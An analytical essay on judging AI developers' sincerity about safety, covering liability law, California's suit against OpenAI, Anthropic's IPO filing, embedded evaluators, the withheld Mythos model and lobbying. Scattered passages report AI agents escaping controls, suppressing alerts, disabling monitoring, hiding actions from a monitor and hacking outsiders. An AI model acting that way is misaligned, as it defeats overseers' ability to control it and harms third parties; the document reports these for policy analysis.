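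The $2,500 penalty in the Unfair Competition Law can add up to a large sum because courts can count each misleading communication separately. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for how it marketed pelvic implants. Penalties for violating FTC orders can also be large. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking a 2012 privacy order.

None of these laws punishes vagueness. American courts generally treat a boast like "safety is our highest priority" as puffery that no reasonable person relies on. They treat a statement of belief as false only if the speaker didn't hold the belief or implied something untrue about its basis. SB 53 also allows a developer to rewrite its framework if it publishes the change and the reasons for it within 30 days. The law therefore deters secret breaches more than before but does little more to deter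 open revision.

No leading developer is known to have paid a penalty under any of these laws for a false claim about catastrophic risk. The SEC brought its first cases over false claims about AI in 2024, against two small investment advisers that had overstated their use of it. They paid a combined $400,000. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required. OpenAI denied this and said the safeguards applied only to models that were also capable of long autonomous work. The dispute was about the wording of the framework, which OpenAI had written itself. The FTC has opened an industry-wide investigation of AI laboratories, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

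### California's case against OpenAI

The first big test began on November 16, 2026, when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he is suing under the Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance (conduct that endangers the community). He alleges that OpenAI told the public it ran its tests under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping. He counts 80 known incidents in all.

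Bonta calls OpenAI's promises about safety deceptive, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out over a problem that every major laboratory had identified. The court has not yet ruled.

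A victory for the state would raise the expected cost of reassuring statements for every developer, but it would be weak evidence of whether OpenAI was sincere. California doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone, so a sincere developer that overestimated its own controls could also lose.

The suit could also make developers less willing to admit problems. Bonta cites OpenAI's report that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and its later research on how hard capable models are to supervise. If prosecutors use such admissions as evidence, a developer that publishes them takes a legal risk that a silent one avoids. A court could reduce this effect by lowering the penalty for prompt disclosure.

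### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its prospectus in late October 2026. The document lists risks on 93 of its 335 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The company warned that AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without enough safeguards and oversight. It also wrote that, with AI models now contributing to its research, progress could go "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* adds that flaws could pass from one generation of models to the next, and that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

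Securities law almost never punishes a company for listing too many risks, so a cautious lawyer would include the danger of extinction even if the executives thought it remote. In the earlier model of cheap talk, an admission of danger was more informative to outsiders than an assurance of safety, but in a prospectus the assurance is often more informative because investors could sue over it. Anthropic did write far more about risk than SpaceX, which used 38 pages even though it also had rockets and satellites to describe.

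Its numbers are more informative than its warnings. The Wall Street Journal, which Mowshowitz quotes, reported that Anthropic owes about $450 billion for cloud computing over seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it can't cancel. That averages $45 billion to $64 billion a year. The company's revenue was $35 billion in the twelve months to September, although revenue in the last three of those months ran at an annual rate of $67 billion.

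Those contracts make it expensive for Anthropic to slow down. During a pause in training, it could use the computers for existing customers or safety research, but it would still have to pay for them without the sales that new models bring. However, the founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, so outside shareholders can't outvote them if the founders decide to accept lower profits for safety.

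*Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reported on a September draft of the filing. In it, Anthropic called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development". It described its safety work as resource-intensive, with unclear returns, and did not disclose how much it spent. Separately, Anthropic had said that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in one week of July went to safety. Anthropic also said in the draft that it believed the market would reward reliable and trustworthy AI. An investor would find it hard to prove that belief false, especially since Anthropic had acknowledged that the returns on safety work were unclear.

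Amodei's public essays from the same weeks sound quite different. In September he warned that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents that took over the entire internet. He also called for developers to slow frontier AI development, and Anthropic released a new Opus model ten days later. The essays and the filing don't strictly contradict each other, since he wanted an industry-wide slowdown and the company told investors what it planned to do without one. But the prospectus is better evidence of what Anthropic will do on its own, because a false statement there could cost billions.

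### Speaking to two audiences

A developer that tells investors one thing and regulators another risks having each group read what the other was told. In 1989, Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons worked out the conditions under which a second audience makes cheap talk more believable.

Suppose a developer knows whether its next model is powerful or ordinary. Investors pay more for a company with a powerful model, but regulators impose stricter rules on it. A developer with an ordinary model gains less from investors by claiming to have a powerful one than a developer that really has one, because its share price falls again once customers try the model. The table uses invented numbers to show what each type of developer gains or loses by claiming that its model is powerful instead of ordinary.

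| The model is really | Effect on investors | Effect on regulators | Total if both hear the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful | +$5 billion | −$3 billion | +$2 billion |
| Ordinary | +$2 billion | −$3 billion | −$1 billion |

If they spoke to each audience privately, both developers would tell investors that their model was powerful and tell regulators that it was ordinary, so neither audience would learn anything. When they make one public statement to both audiences, the developer with the powerful model says so, and the other admits that its model is ordinary. Farrell and Gibbons call this *mutual discipline*.

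A second audience can stop a developer from reporting honestly. Suppose a developer finds a security flaw, and a government agency's help in fixing it would be worth $1 billion to the developer. A false report would cost the developer $1 billion, so the agency can believe what it hears in private. But if customers could also hear the report and would take away $3 billion of business, the developer would keep quiet. SB 53 takes account of this by keeping developers' safety incident reports to the state out of public records.

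In one respect, Anthropic's warnings are made under conditions that can discipline what the company says, because investors, regulators and opponents in court can all read them. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, notes that the company told shareholders its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation", which means a warning is no longer cheap talk when it gives evidence to people suing the company.

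Speaking to several audiences at once helps keep a developer honest only if those audiences want different things to be true. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, the prospectus suggests that Anthropic is the company best placed to deal with AI risk. Investors, regulators and recruits would all reward a developer they believed to be both powerful and unusually responsible, so making this claim to all of them doesn't make it more credible.

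### One framework for the law and another for itself

Anthropic wrote a safety framework for SB 53, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Mowshowitz takes this as proof that the company will make one submission for the law and a different one "for real", and he worries that developers could game legally required risk reports in the same way.

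SB 53 encourages developers to keep their binding commitments and voluntary goals in separate documents. Because the law penalizes a developer for failing to follow its own framework, a cautious lawyer will include only what the company is sure it can do and leave its ambitions for a document the law doesn't govern. When Anthropic published its compliance framework in December 2025, it said its voluntary policy would reflect its view of best practice and might go beyond the law or differ from it. That is a fair reason to have two documents, since developers would probably set fewer voluntary goals if the law made them all binding.

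Readers may mistakenly assume that the law enforces both documents. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the one with the published roadmap, the outside reviews and the commitments related to competitors, and the company loosened it in February. Some law still applies to it, since SB 53 separately forbids false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, and the FTC can act against deceptive claims wherever they appear. But these rules cover lying about a voluntary plan, which is different from failing to carry it out.

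A developer isn't being deceptive just because it has both a voluntary policy and a compliance framework. A charge of deception would be much stronger if Anthropic gave the state a lower estimate of some risk than it gave its own board, or if the compliance framework permitted a release that the voluntary policy ruled out. An assessor can compare the two documents clause by clause to see which promises appear in both, and so have a legal penalty behind them, and which appear only in the voluntary policy and depend mostly on Anthropic's reputation.

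### When silence counts against a developer

A developer can avoid lying by saying nothing. Grossman and Milgrom showed that silence should not help it if others can verify what it might have said.

Suppose every developer has a safety score from 0 to 100, all scores are equally likely, and an independent laboratory can confirm any score a developer publishes. If outsiders assumed that silent developers averaged 50, every developer above 50 would publish. The silent ones would then average 25, so those above 25 would publish too. This continues until only the developers with the lowest scores have any reason to stay silent, and outsiders correctly assume that silent developers have the lowest scores.

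Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that the argument fails if outsiders can't tell whether a developer has a score. Suppose there is only a 50% chance that a given developer has run the test. Developers with scores below 41 can then stay silent and be mistaken for those that never tested, and outsiders should estimate a score of 41 for any silent developer. If the chance is 90%, only developers with scores below 24 stay silent, and at 99%, only those below 9.

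Publishing itself can also harm a developer by revealing trade secrets or helping someone who is suing it. If that harm were as bad for a developer as losing 10 points of trust, those with scores below 20 would keep quiet even when everyone knew they had been tested.

Outsiders gain a lot from knowing which tests a developer has run, even before they see results. Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro drew criticism within days because outsiders knew Google must have tested the model. They can infer much less from a company's silence about threats from its own staff, since they may not know whether it tested for them. A rule requiring developers to list their tests in advance would remove much of this ambiguity. It would also have to cover decisions not to test, since a developer that expects a bad result may choose not to run the test.

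### What embedded evaluators can see

An *embedded evaluator* is an outside researcher who works inside a developer's offices and can see what the company chose not to publish. In September 2026, Amodei and Altman pledged to give such evaluators employee-like access. Rubio-Licht reported that Amodei also wanted them to "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments".

Anthropic has come closer than OpenAI to keeping its pledge. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes an agreement under which six people from METR get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. In the lowest tier, evaluators such as the biosafety group SecureBio conduct narrower reviews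 and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

OpenAI's agreements, announced on November 16 with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, are much narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not "employee-like". Its staff get six weeks with a handful of models, selected evaluations and records of earlier tests. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them. METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was less than METR had proposed.

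In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx complained that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that nobody has yet set standards for such work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

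OpenAI has some reason for caution, since an evaluator who later joined a rival could take secrets along. Its employees have reason to be cautious too. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* notes that OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for improperly sharing information during an outside safety project. All three called the new terms a retreat from Altman's pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, had asked colleagues why auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access when Altman had already publicly promised access, and said nobody had a good answer.

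The developers choose their own evaluators. OpenAI must also approve the individual Transluce staff, although Transluce takes no payment beyond the use of computers and office space. Anthropic's first choice was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators objected to embedded evaluators having other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Suppose that the joint business earns Accenture $300 million a year and the evaluation earns it $20 million. A report that angered Anthropic could then put $320 million a year at risk, 16 times the evaluation fee. Accenture would have its own reputation to protect, but outsiders would reasonably trust a favorable report from it less than one from a nonprofit with no other services to sell.

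Evaluators have shown that they will publish unfavorable findings. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automated AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, a staff survey on which Anthropic relied had too small a sample and poorly framed questions. Anthropic's willingness to submit to that review is better evidence than any sentence in its prospectus about the same risk. The criticism also makes any future approval from METR more credible.

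Agreements differ on what evaluators may say about missing information. The oldest in the table is a pilot from July and August in which two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring system. The researchers found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received 61 pages, and the public got a broad summary.

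| Agreement | What the developer can keep out | Can evaluators tell the public that something is missing? |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer pilot | Everything beyond a summary, and sensitive details within it | Not where OpenAI made redactions |
| METR at Anthropic | Narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture | Yes, and whether they think the removal justified |
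| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavorable | Yes, and how it limits their conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside the company | Yes, including which requests for access OpenAI refused |

During the summer pilot, outsiders could not tell whether silence meant that OpenAI had removed a finding or that there had never been one. Under the newer terms, outsiders can see a refusal and hold it against the company, even if they never learn what was in the document. Transluce will also give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on material that the public can't see.

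Real access could also separate sincere developers from insincere ones. In the earlier example, access cost a developer $60 million a year and earned it $100 million in goodwill. Suppose also that evaluators have a 50% chance of exposing a developer that secretly skips its promised tests, and that exposure would cost the developer $500 million. That developer would lose $210 million on average by granting access, while one that runs its tests would still gain $40 million.

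The calculation holds only if the evaluators check whether the developer does what it promised. Mowshowitz points out that none of OpenAI's four assessments covers whether the company follows its own safety practices. They examine its models, monitoring and tests. This may well make the models safer, but a developer secretly breaking its commitments could sign the same agreements with little fear of exposure. OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow the pilot in early 2027 with a broader assessment that covers how test results affect release decisions. By then, Transluce should also have published which of its requests OpenAI turned down.

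## Testing other explanations for costly behavior

Embedded evaluators may be able to confirm that a developer held back a model, but they can't always find out why. A company might delay a launch because it lacks the chips to serve customers. It might warn of catastrophe because the warning makes its product sound powerful, or support a law because complying would be harder for its rivals. An assessor can test each explanation by looking for evidence that the explanation predicts but a concern for safety does not.

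### Spare capacity and a comfortable lead

Holding back a model costs little if few people would have paid for it. In 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2, said the full version was too dangerous to publish, and released it later that year. Bau (2026), in *Dario's Weird Race to the Top*, recalls that the gesture "felt like theater" because OpenAI had nothing at stake. Romero (2026), in *What Happens When AI Gets Too Good at One Thing*, is inclined to think OpenAI was worried. Both could be right, because there was hardly any market for language models in 2019, and OpenAI would have lost little revenue by waiting whether it was worried or only wanted publicity.

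Many companies, by contrast, would have bought Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced it on April 7, 2026, but offered it only to about 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, according to Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* Anthropic said the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the industry needed time to prepare. The partners were to use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems, under a program called Project Glasswing. The software developer Simon Willison wrote in the title of his post on Project Glasswing (2026) that the restriction sounded necessary. On June 9 Anthropic released a public version, Claude Fable 5, saying it now had more confidence in its safeguards, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026).

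Amodei said that Anthropic had sacrificed much of its lead and added that selling Mythos to everyone would have been "much more economically rational", according to the full text in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

The size of that lead depends on the task. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* lists Anthropic's published scores. On a difficult software engineering test, Mythos scored 77.8% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 57.7%. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Mythos scored 94.5% and Google's best model scored 94.3%. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3* reports that the technology writer Ramez Naam combined many tests and concluded that Claude had gone from well behind OpenAI's models to narrowly ahead. It also reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disputed Naam's method.

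A developer with a lead still loses money by delaying a launch, but less than a developer without one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer is four months ahead and can earn an extra $300 million a month until its rivals catch up. If it waits two months, it loses $600 million but is still ahead when it launches. A developer with no lead might lose $1.5 billion over the same two months, because customers would switch to a rival and stay there.

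The length of the delay is also uncertain. Amodei counts from February, when Anthropic first had the model, but any developer spends some time testing before a launch. OpenAI spent about seven months on this with GPT-4. Only nine weeks passed between the announcement of Mythos and the release of Fable 5. An assessor should count only the weeks beyond what a purely profit-seeking company would have spent on testing.

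A shortage of chips could have meant that Anthropic gave up little during those weeks. R&D World argues that scarce computing power probably influenced the decision. Three days before the announcement, Anthropic stopped customers from using their Claude subscriptions with outside agent software such as OpenClaw, and the head of its coding product explained that the company had to manage capacity. Its chatbot had been down for about 27 hours over the previous 90 days (98.73% availability).

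Suppose a developer's chips earn $1 billion a month running its old model and would earn $1.2 billion running the new one. If every chip is busy, withholding the new model costs $200 million a month, or $400 million over two months. If the developer also has idle chips that could earn $600 million a month serving the new model to new customers, withholding it costs $800 million a month, or $1.6 billion over two months. If convincing outsiders of its sincerity is worth $600 million, as in the earlier delay example, an insincere developer would copy a two-month delay when it was short of chips but not when it had plenty.

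However, a company that is short of chips can raise a model's price or limit how much each customer uses, without withholding the model. Anthropic instead restricted who could use Mythos and for what purpose, and it gave the partners $100 million in credits for computing time that it could presumably have sold. R&D World sees the credits as a way of directing scarce capacity to the most valuable corporate customers. The partner list fits both that explanation and the official one, because companies such as Apple and JPMorgan Chase are rich and run software that millions of people depend on.

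The end of the delay fits more than one explanation. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic hid Mythos 5 limits on ML research* reports that some people think new deals for computing power made the June release possible. The safeguards had also improved by then, and Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares just over a week before the release.

The two explanations, a chip shortage and concern for safety, predict different behavior when chips and safeguards aren't ready at the same time. If a developer has idle chips and still withholds a model until its safeguards work, a shortage can't explain the delay. If it releases the model as soon as the chips arrive, with the safeguards unfinished, safety probably wasn't the reason for the wait. An assessor could also check whether the developer gives scarce access to people who matter for security but can't pay, such as volunteers who maintain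 widely used software.

Until such evidence appears, an outsider can average over the possibilities. Suppose that 90% of sincere developers and 70% of insincere ones would have restricted Mythos if they were short of chips, compared with 80% and 20% if they had plenty. An outsider who starts with a 40% belief in Anthropic's sincerity should raise it to 46% if they know there was a shortage, 73% if they know there was none, and 56% if they think the two are equally likely.

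Self-protection may be a better alternative explanation than either chips or Anthropic's lead. If criminals had used Mythos to shut down hospitals or banks, Anthropic would have faced lawsuits and probably harsh new rules just before it sold shares. This motive is weaker when a danger is remote or nobody could trace the harm to a particular company's model.

The restriction had some value for safety, whatever its motive. According to Constantin, Anthropic said by October that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. The partners therefore had about six months to repair their systems before a comparable model appeared outside Anthropic's control.

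### Warnings as advertising

Big Technology asked whether "most dangerous" had become a new way of saying "most powerful". In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz gave a reason to believe Anthropic's claims about Mythos. Dozens of large technology companies had the model and could check the claims, so a false one would have backfired quickly. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute was less satisfied, noting that Anthropic hadn't compared Mythos with conventional tools for finding software flaws or reported how often it raised false alarms.

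Even if the claims are accurate, they could still be advertising. A carmaker that warns drivers about its engine's extraordinary power may be both telling the truth and hoping to sell cars.

Warnings about human extinction are much harder for customers to check. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) examined what the heads of the two companies had to gain from describing such dangers to the United Nations in September 2026. Experts and former government evaluators suggested that, with elections and planned share sales approaching, the companies wanted public favor and a chance to set the terms of their own oversight. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, thought that talk of future catastrophe also distracted from present harms, such as the military use of AI to kill people.

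Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* bases its case on dates. Three days after Anthropic's confidential filing in June, co-founder Jack Clark helped write an essay about AI systems building their successors. Amodei called for a slowdown ten days before the launch of a new Claude model in September, and he published a second essay eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading in November. The writer admits he can't prove that anyone chose these dates deliberately.

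Coincidence is a reasonable explanation for safety warnings that come close to a launch or funding round, because a large AI company is nearly always about to launch something or raise money. Suppose it has twelve such events a year, evenly spaced. About 76% of all days then fall within eleven days of an event, and there is a 43% chance that three warnings on random dates would all fall that close to one. The timing would be stronger evidence against coincidence if the company issued warnings only around these events and none during long gaps between them.

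Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied to the cynics in October 2026. He considers the stories about hype, distraction and regulatory capture "clearly false" and gives three reasons.

He argues first that experts with no company to promote are just as worried. He says that in a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. But the survey's published range was about 38% to 51%, depending on the question's wording. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, became prominent critics in 2023. Hinton left Google to do so. The third, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company and says he isn't worried.

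Alexander's second argument is that the executives feared AI before they had anything to sell. In 2013, when he didn't work in technology, Amodei took part in a written debate about the dangers of superintelligence. Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014, and Altman expressed similar fears ten months before he founded OpenAI. Alexander also thinks such a plot would be "incredibly dumb", and later events give that view some support. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies partly on the company's own admissions, and a think tank quoted Anthropic's warnings when it sided with the Pentagon.

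The first two arguments make it very unlikely that the companies invented the danger to raise their share prices. They are weaker evidence on whether the executives would give up profit to reduce it. Altman's best-known early remark was that AI would probably end the world but that "in the meantime there will be great companies". He may have been joking, though Alexander doubts it. Someone who meant it could be frightened of AI and still refuse to lose customers to reduce the danger.

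Early fears don't explain every later warning. An executive can believe a warning and still time it for marketing purposes. So outsiders can accept Alexander's conclusion about what the executives believe without treating each new warning as a sacrifice.

Advertising and honest concern would lead a company to write different things. A company that wants to advertise has reason to describe how powerful its models are, but not its own incompetence. Amodei's September essay did some of both, including two admissions that would not help to sell Claude. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), he admitted that Anthropic had had incidents similar to OpenAI's, though less serious, partly because it had failed to filter out faulty training environments. He also wrote that the company still understood only a tiny fraction of what happens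 inside its models.

Anthropic was less frank elsewhere. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI pointed out that Anthropic had told Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were best understood as caused by a misconfiguration, not as evidence that the model had bad goals. The company later retreated from that account. An assessor looking for honest warnings should therefore check whether a developer volunteers embarrassing details to people who can regulate it.

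### Employees who gave up their shares

Alexander also cites people who left AI companies at their own expense. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, although he expected this could cost him about $2 million in shares. He then started a nonprofit that warns about AI. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, probably giving up millions of dollars, because he thought the company was "gambling with our lives".

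These resignations were costly signals by individuals. Someone who only wanted attention would have lost less money by keeping the shares and complaining a year later. Even an employee who resigned in the hope of fame or a new career would probably earn less than by staying. The resignations are therefore good evidence that some people with inside knowledge believe the danger is real, which counts against the theory that the warnings are only advertising.

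Protest resignations don't show that the employer would make a similar sacrifice. Coxon lost money, while Anthropic lost an employee it could probably replace. If anything, a protest resignation counts slightly against the employer, because someone who saw its conduct from inside thought it fell short. How much it counts depends on how often such people leave companies that are sincere about their safety commitments, compared with companies that aren't.

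Suppose that 200 people work on safety at a company, and that each year 1% of them would resign in protest if its leaders were sincere and 3% if they were not. That means an average of two resignations a year if the leaders are sincere and six if they are not. At least one resignation is very likely in either case, so an outsider who sees a 40% chance that the leaders are sincere should lower it only to 37% on learning that someone resigned. If exactly six people resigned and each decided independently, the chance should fall to about 5%. In practice, one departure often prompts others, so six resignations would be weaker evidence of insincerity.

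An employer can also benefit from a sacrifice that it didn't make. ABC News reports that AI companies used Coxon's post to promote their own safety efforts. Infobae observes that Amodei, in an essay published soon afterwards, agreed with Coxon's diagnosis almost point by point but did not commit Anthropic to slowing down alone. Amodei could give up little and still repeat most of a warning that had required a sacrifice from Coxon.

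An employer's response to a resignation is better evidence of its sincerity than the resignation is. A sincere developer that learned why its staff were leaving would be more likely than an insincere one to change the practice they objected to and let them speak freely and keep their vested shares. OpenAI dropped its threat to take back vested shares in 2024, but only after journalists had exposed it, when even an insincere company would have wanted to drop it.

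### Laws that would burden rivals

A company can support regulation because it expects the rules to hurt its competitors more. The newsletter AI Central argues that the leading laboratories already have safety teams and outside evaluators, so rules requiring them would mainly burden smaller companies and those that publish their models for anyone to download. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has described the laboratories' safety campaign as an attempt to lock out competitors.

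If complying with a law costs $50 million a year, it takes 0.1% of the revenue of a company with sales of $50 billion and 10% of the revenue of one with $500 million. But this argument doesn't work for a law that exempts the smaller company. It also implies that the richest developers will usually support regulation, and they haven't.

| Proposal | Who would bear the cost | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta and Google |
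|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | Developers spending more than $100 million to train a model | Asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Opposed | Opposed |
| California's SB 53 (2025, now law) | Mainly developers of the largest models with revenue above $500 million | Endorsed | Asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European rules | Trade groups representing them opposed it |
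| New York's RAISE Act (signed in 2025) | Much the same companies | Criticized an early version, then supported it | Welcomed it after the governor signed it | Trade groups representing them opposed it |
| Ban on state AI laws (2025, dropped by the Senate) | No developer, since it would have relieved them all | Opposed | Had asked Washington for relief from state laws | Favored federal rules in place of state ones |

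Google and Meta could have afforded to comply with SB 1047 more easily than anyone, yet they opposed it. Meta had a particular reason, because it published its models and feared liability for what others did with them. Elon Musk supported the bill although his company xAI, then a newcomer, would have had to comply. He may have done so because he was worried about AI, as he had been for a decade, or because he was pleased to see OpenAI restrained.

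Anthropic's record on AI regulation is less consistent than its reputation suggests. Amodei admits to "mixed feelings" about SB 1047 in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. When New York was debating the RAISE Act, Jack Clark complained that its fines could hurt smaller companies. A firm trying to burden small rivals would have had no reason to raise that objection.

A stronger version of the accusation is that a law can burden large rivals too, by requiring what its supporter already does. Anthropic published a safety framework and long reports on its models before SB 53. Suppose the law cost Anthropic an extra $5 million a year and cost a rival with no safety staff $50 million. A company interested only in profit might support such a law, even though it exempted every small developer. Amodei replies that supporting SB 53 was politically dangerous at the time and that Anthropic wanted a stronger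 law than the one that passed.

An assessor could check whether a developer supports rules that would force it to change its own behavior. In June 2026 Amodei proposed that the government should have the power to block dangerous models. His company was fighting the same government in court, and this power would have given officials another way to hurt it, so the proposal would have been an odd way to gain an advantage. He did ask for safeguards against political favoritism, but they might not have fully protected his company.

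The proposal was also unlikely to become law soon. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* described it as far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, and predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of marketing or trying to lock in its dominance. If Amodei saw a 3% chance that it would pass, and a 20% chance that officials would then block a release worth $5 billion to Anthropic, the expected cost was only $30 million. He says critics attacked the company intensely for the idea, and that harm didn't depend on whether the proposal passed.

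Self-interest could also explain Anthropic's support for restricting sales of advanced chips to China, since the restrictions hold back Chinese developers that compete with it. But the restrictions would also hold back OpenAI's Chinese competitors, and Mowshowitz says OpenAI has stopped supporting such controls. If every American developer gained from the controls on balance, we would expect them all to be in favor. Amodei also says Anthropic's position has caused trouble with business partners on which it depends heavily.

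### Where the political money goes

Companies can endorse a law for free, but lobbying and campaign donations cost them money. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who support AI regulation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million of their own money to Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict state rules. The group's first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Meta set aside about $65 million for its own groups to support state politicians who are friendly to the industry. Google has worked mainly through its lobbyists and trade groups.

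What a company spends money to promote or oppose is more informative than how much it spends. Meta's contributions show that it expects strict state laws to be expensive, which it would probably expect whether or not its executives cared about safety. Anthropic gave $20 million to promote rules that would bind it as well. That was less than half a percent of its 2025 revenue, so even a modest commercial advantage from them could have justified the gift. But by giving it, Anthropic also made enemies in an administration that was about to punish the company over its dispute with the Pentagon.

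Lobbying totals are harder to interpret. Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, compared with roughly $3 million each for OpenAI and Anthropic, but much of Meta's lobbying had nothing to do with AI. American companies must report which bills they lobbied on, but not which side they took. OpenAI could therefore have endorsed safety rules in public while asking legislators in private to weaken them, and these reports would not show it. AI Central reports that OpenAI reversed its opposition to California's safety bills in September 2026. A good test of that reversal would be to ask the bills' sponsors whether OpenAI's lobbyists changed their requests too.

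Anthropic's private requests became public in October 2026, when the draft bill it had been showing to congressional staff leaked. Under the draft, according to Tech Trenches, only the Commerce Department could have asked a court to stop a model, and only if the model posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The draft would also have overridden state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Critics said these included parts of SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed.

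The draft would have removed state rules, which would have helped every large developer, so it doesn't fit the theory that Anthropic wanted to burden its rivals. It is consistent with a more ordinary motive, that Anthropic wanted one predictable set of rules, preferably mild ones. Mowshowitz found the draft stronger than an existing federal proposal in some ways and weaker in others, and wasn't sure it was better than passing nothing.

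After the leak, an Anthropic policy official said the company would revise the part about state laws. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Anthropic might have changed its mind because of the criticism, or it might have changed only what it says in public. The text of the next bill it gives congressional staff should show which.

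### When several motives point the same way

Few large companies do anything for a single reason, so an assessor should ask how much of the cost the selfish motives can explain.

Suppose that withholding a model for two months costs a developer $1 billion in lost sales. If the delay also saves it $300 million in expected lawsuit costs and brings publicity worth $200 million, the selfish benefits total $500 million. The developer must then have either valued something else, possibly safety, at $500 million or more, or misjudged the figures. If outsiders think the selfish benefits could be anywhere between $300 million and $1.2 billion, safety could have been worth anything from nothing to $700 million or more to the developer.

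Critics who attribute a $1 billion sacrifice to $200 million of free publicity leave most of it unexplained. Defenders need to show that fear changed the executives' decision, not only that the executives were frightened, since the company might have done the same for profit.

Comparing several acts helps more than studying one, because the same selfish motive rarely explains them all. A shortage of chips might explain why Anthropic restricted Mythos in April, but it doesn't explain the company's strict biological safeguards, which it has kept through later releases. A wish to hold back rivals doesn't explain those safeguards either, because they don't burden rivals. Fear of lawsuits could explain both the restriction and the safeguards, so an assessor should look next for a safeguard against a harm that nobody could trace to the company.

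Some of Anthropic's beliefs make this comparison harder. Amodei argues that his strategy works far better if the company stays at the frontier, and Calvin quotes a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". A company that sincerely believes this can justify raising money, buying chips and launching models as contributions to safety, but an insincere company would do the same. The sincere and insincere companies would behave differently only when staying ahead conflicts with being careful, such as when a finished model fails a safety test and a rival is about to launch.

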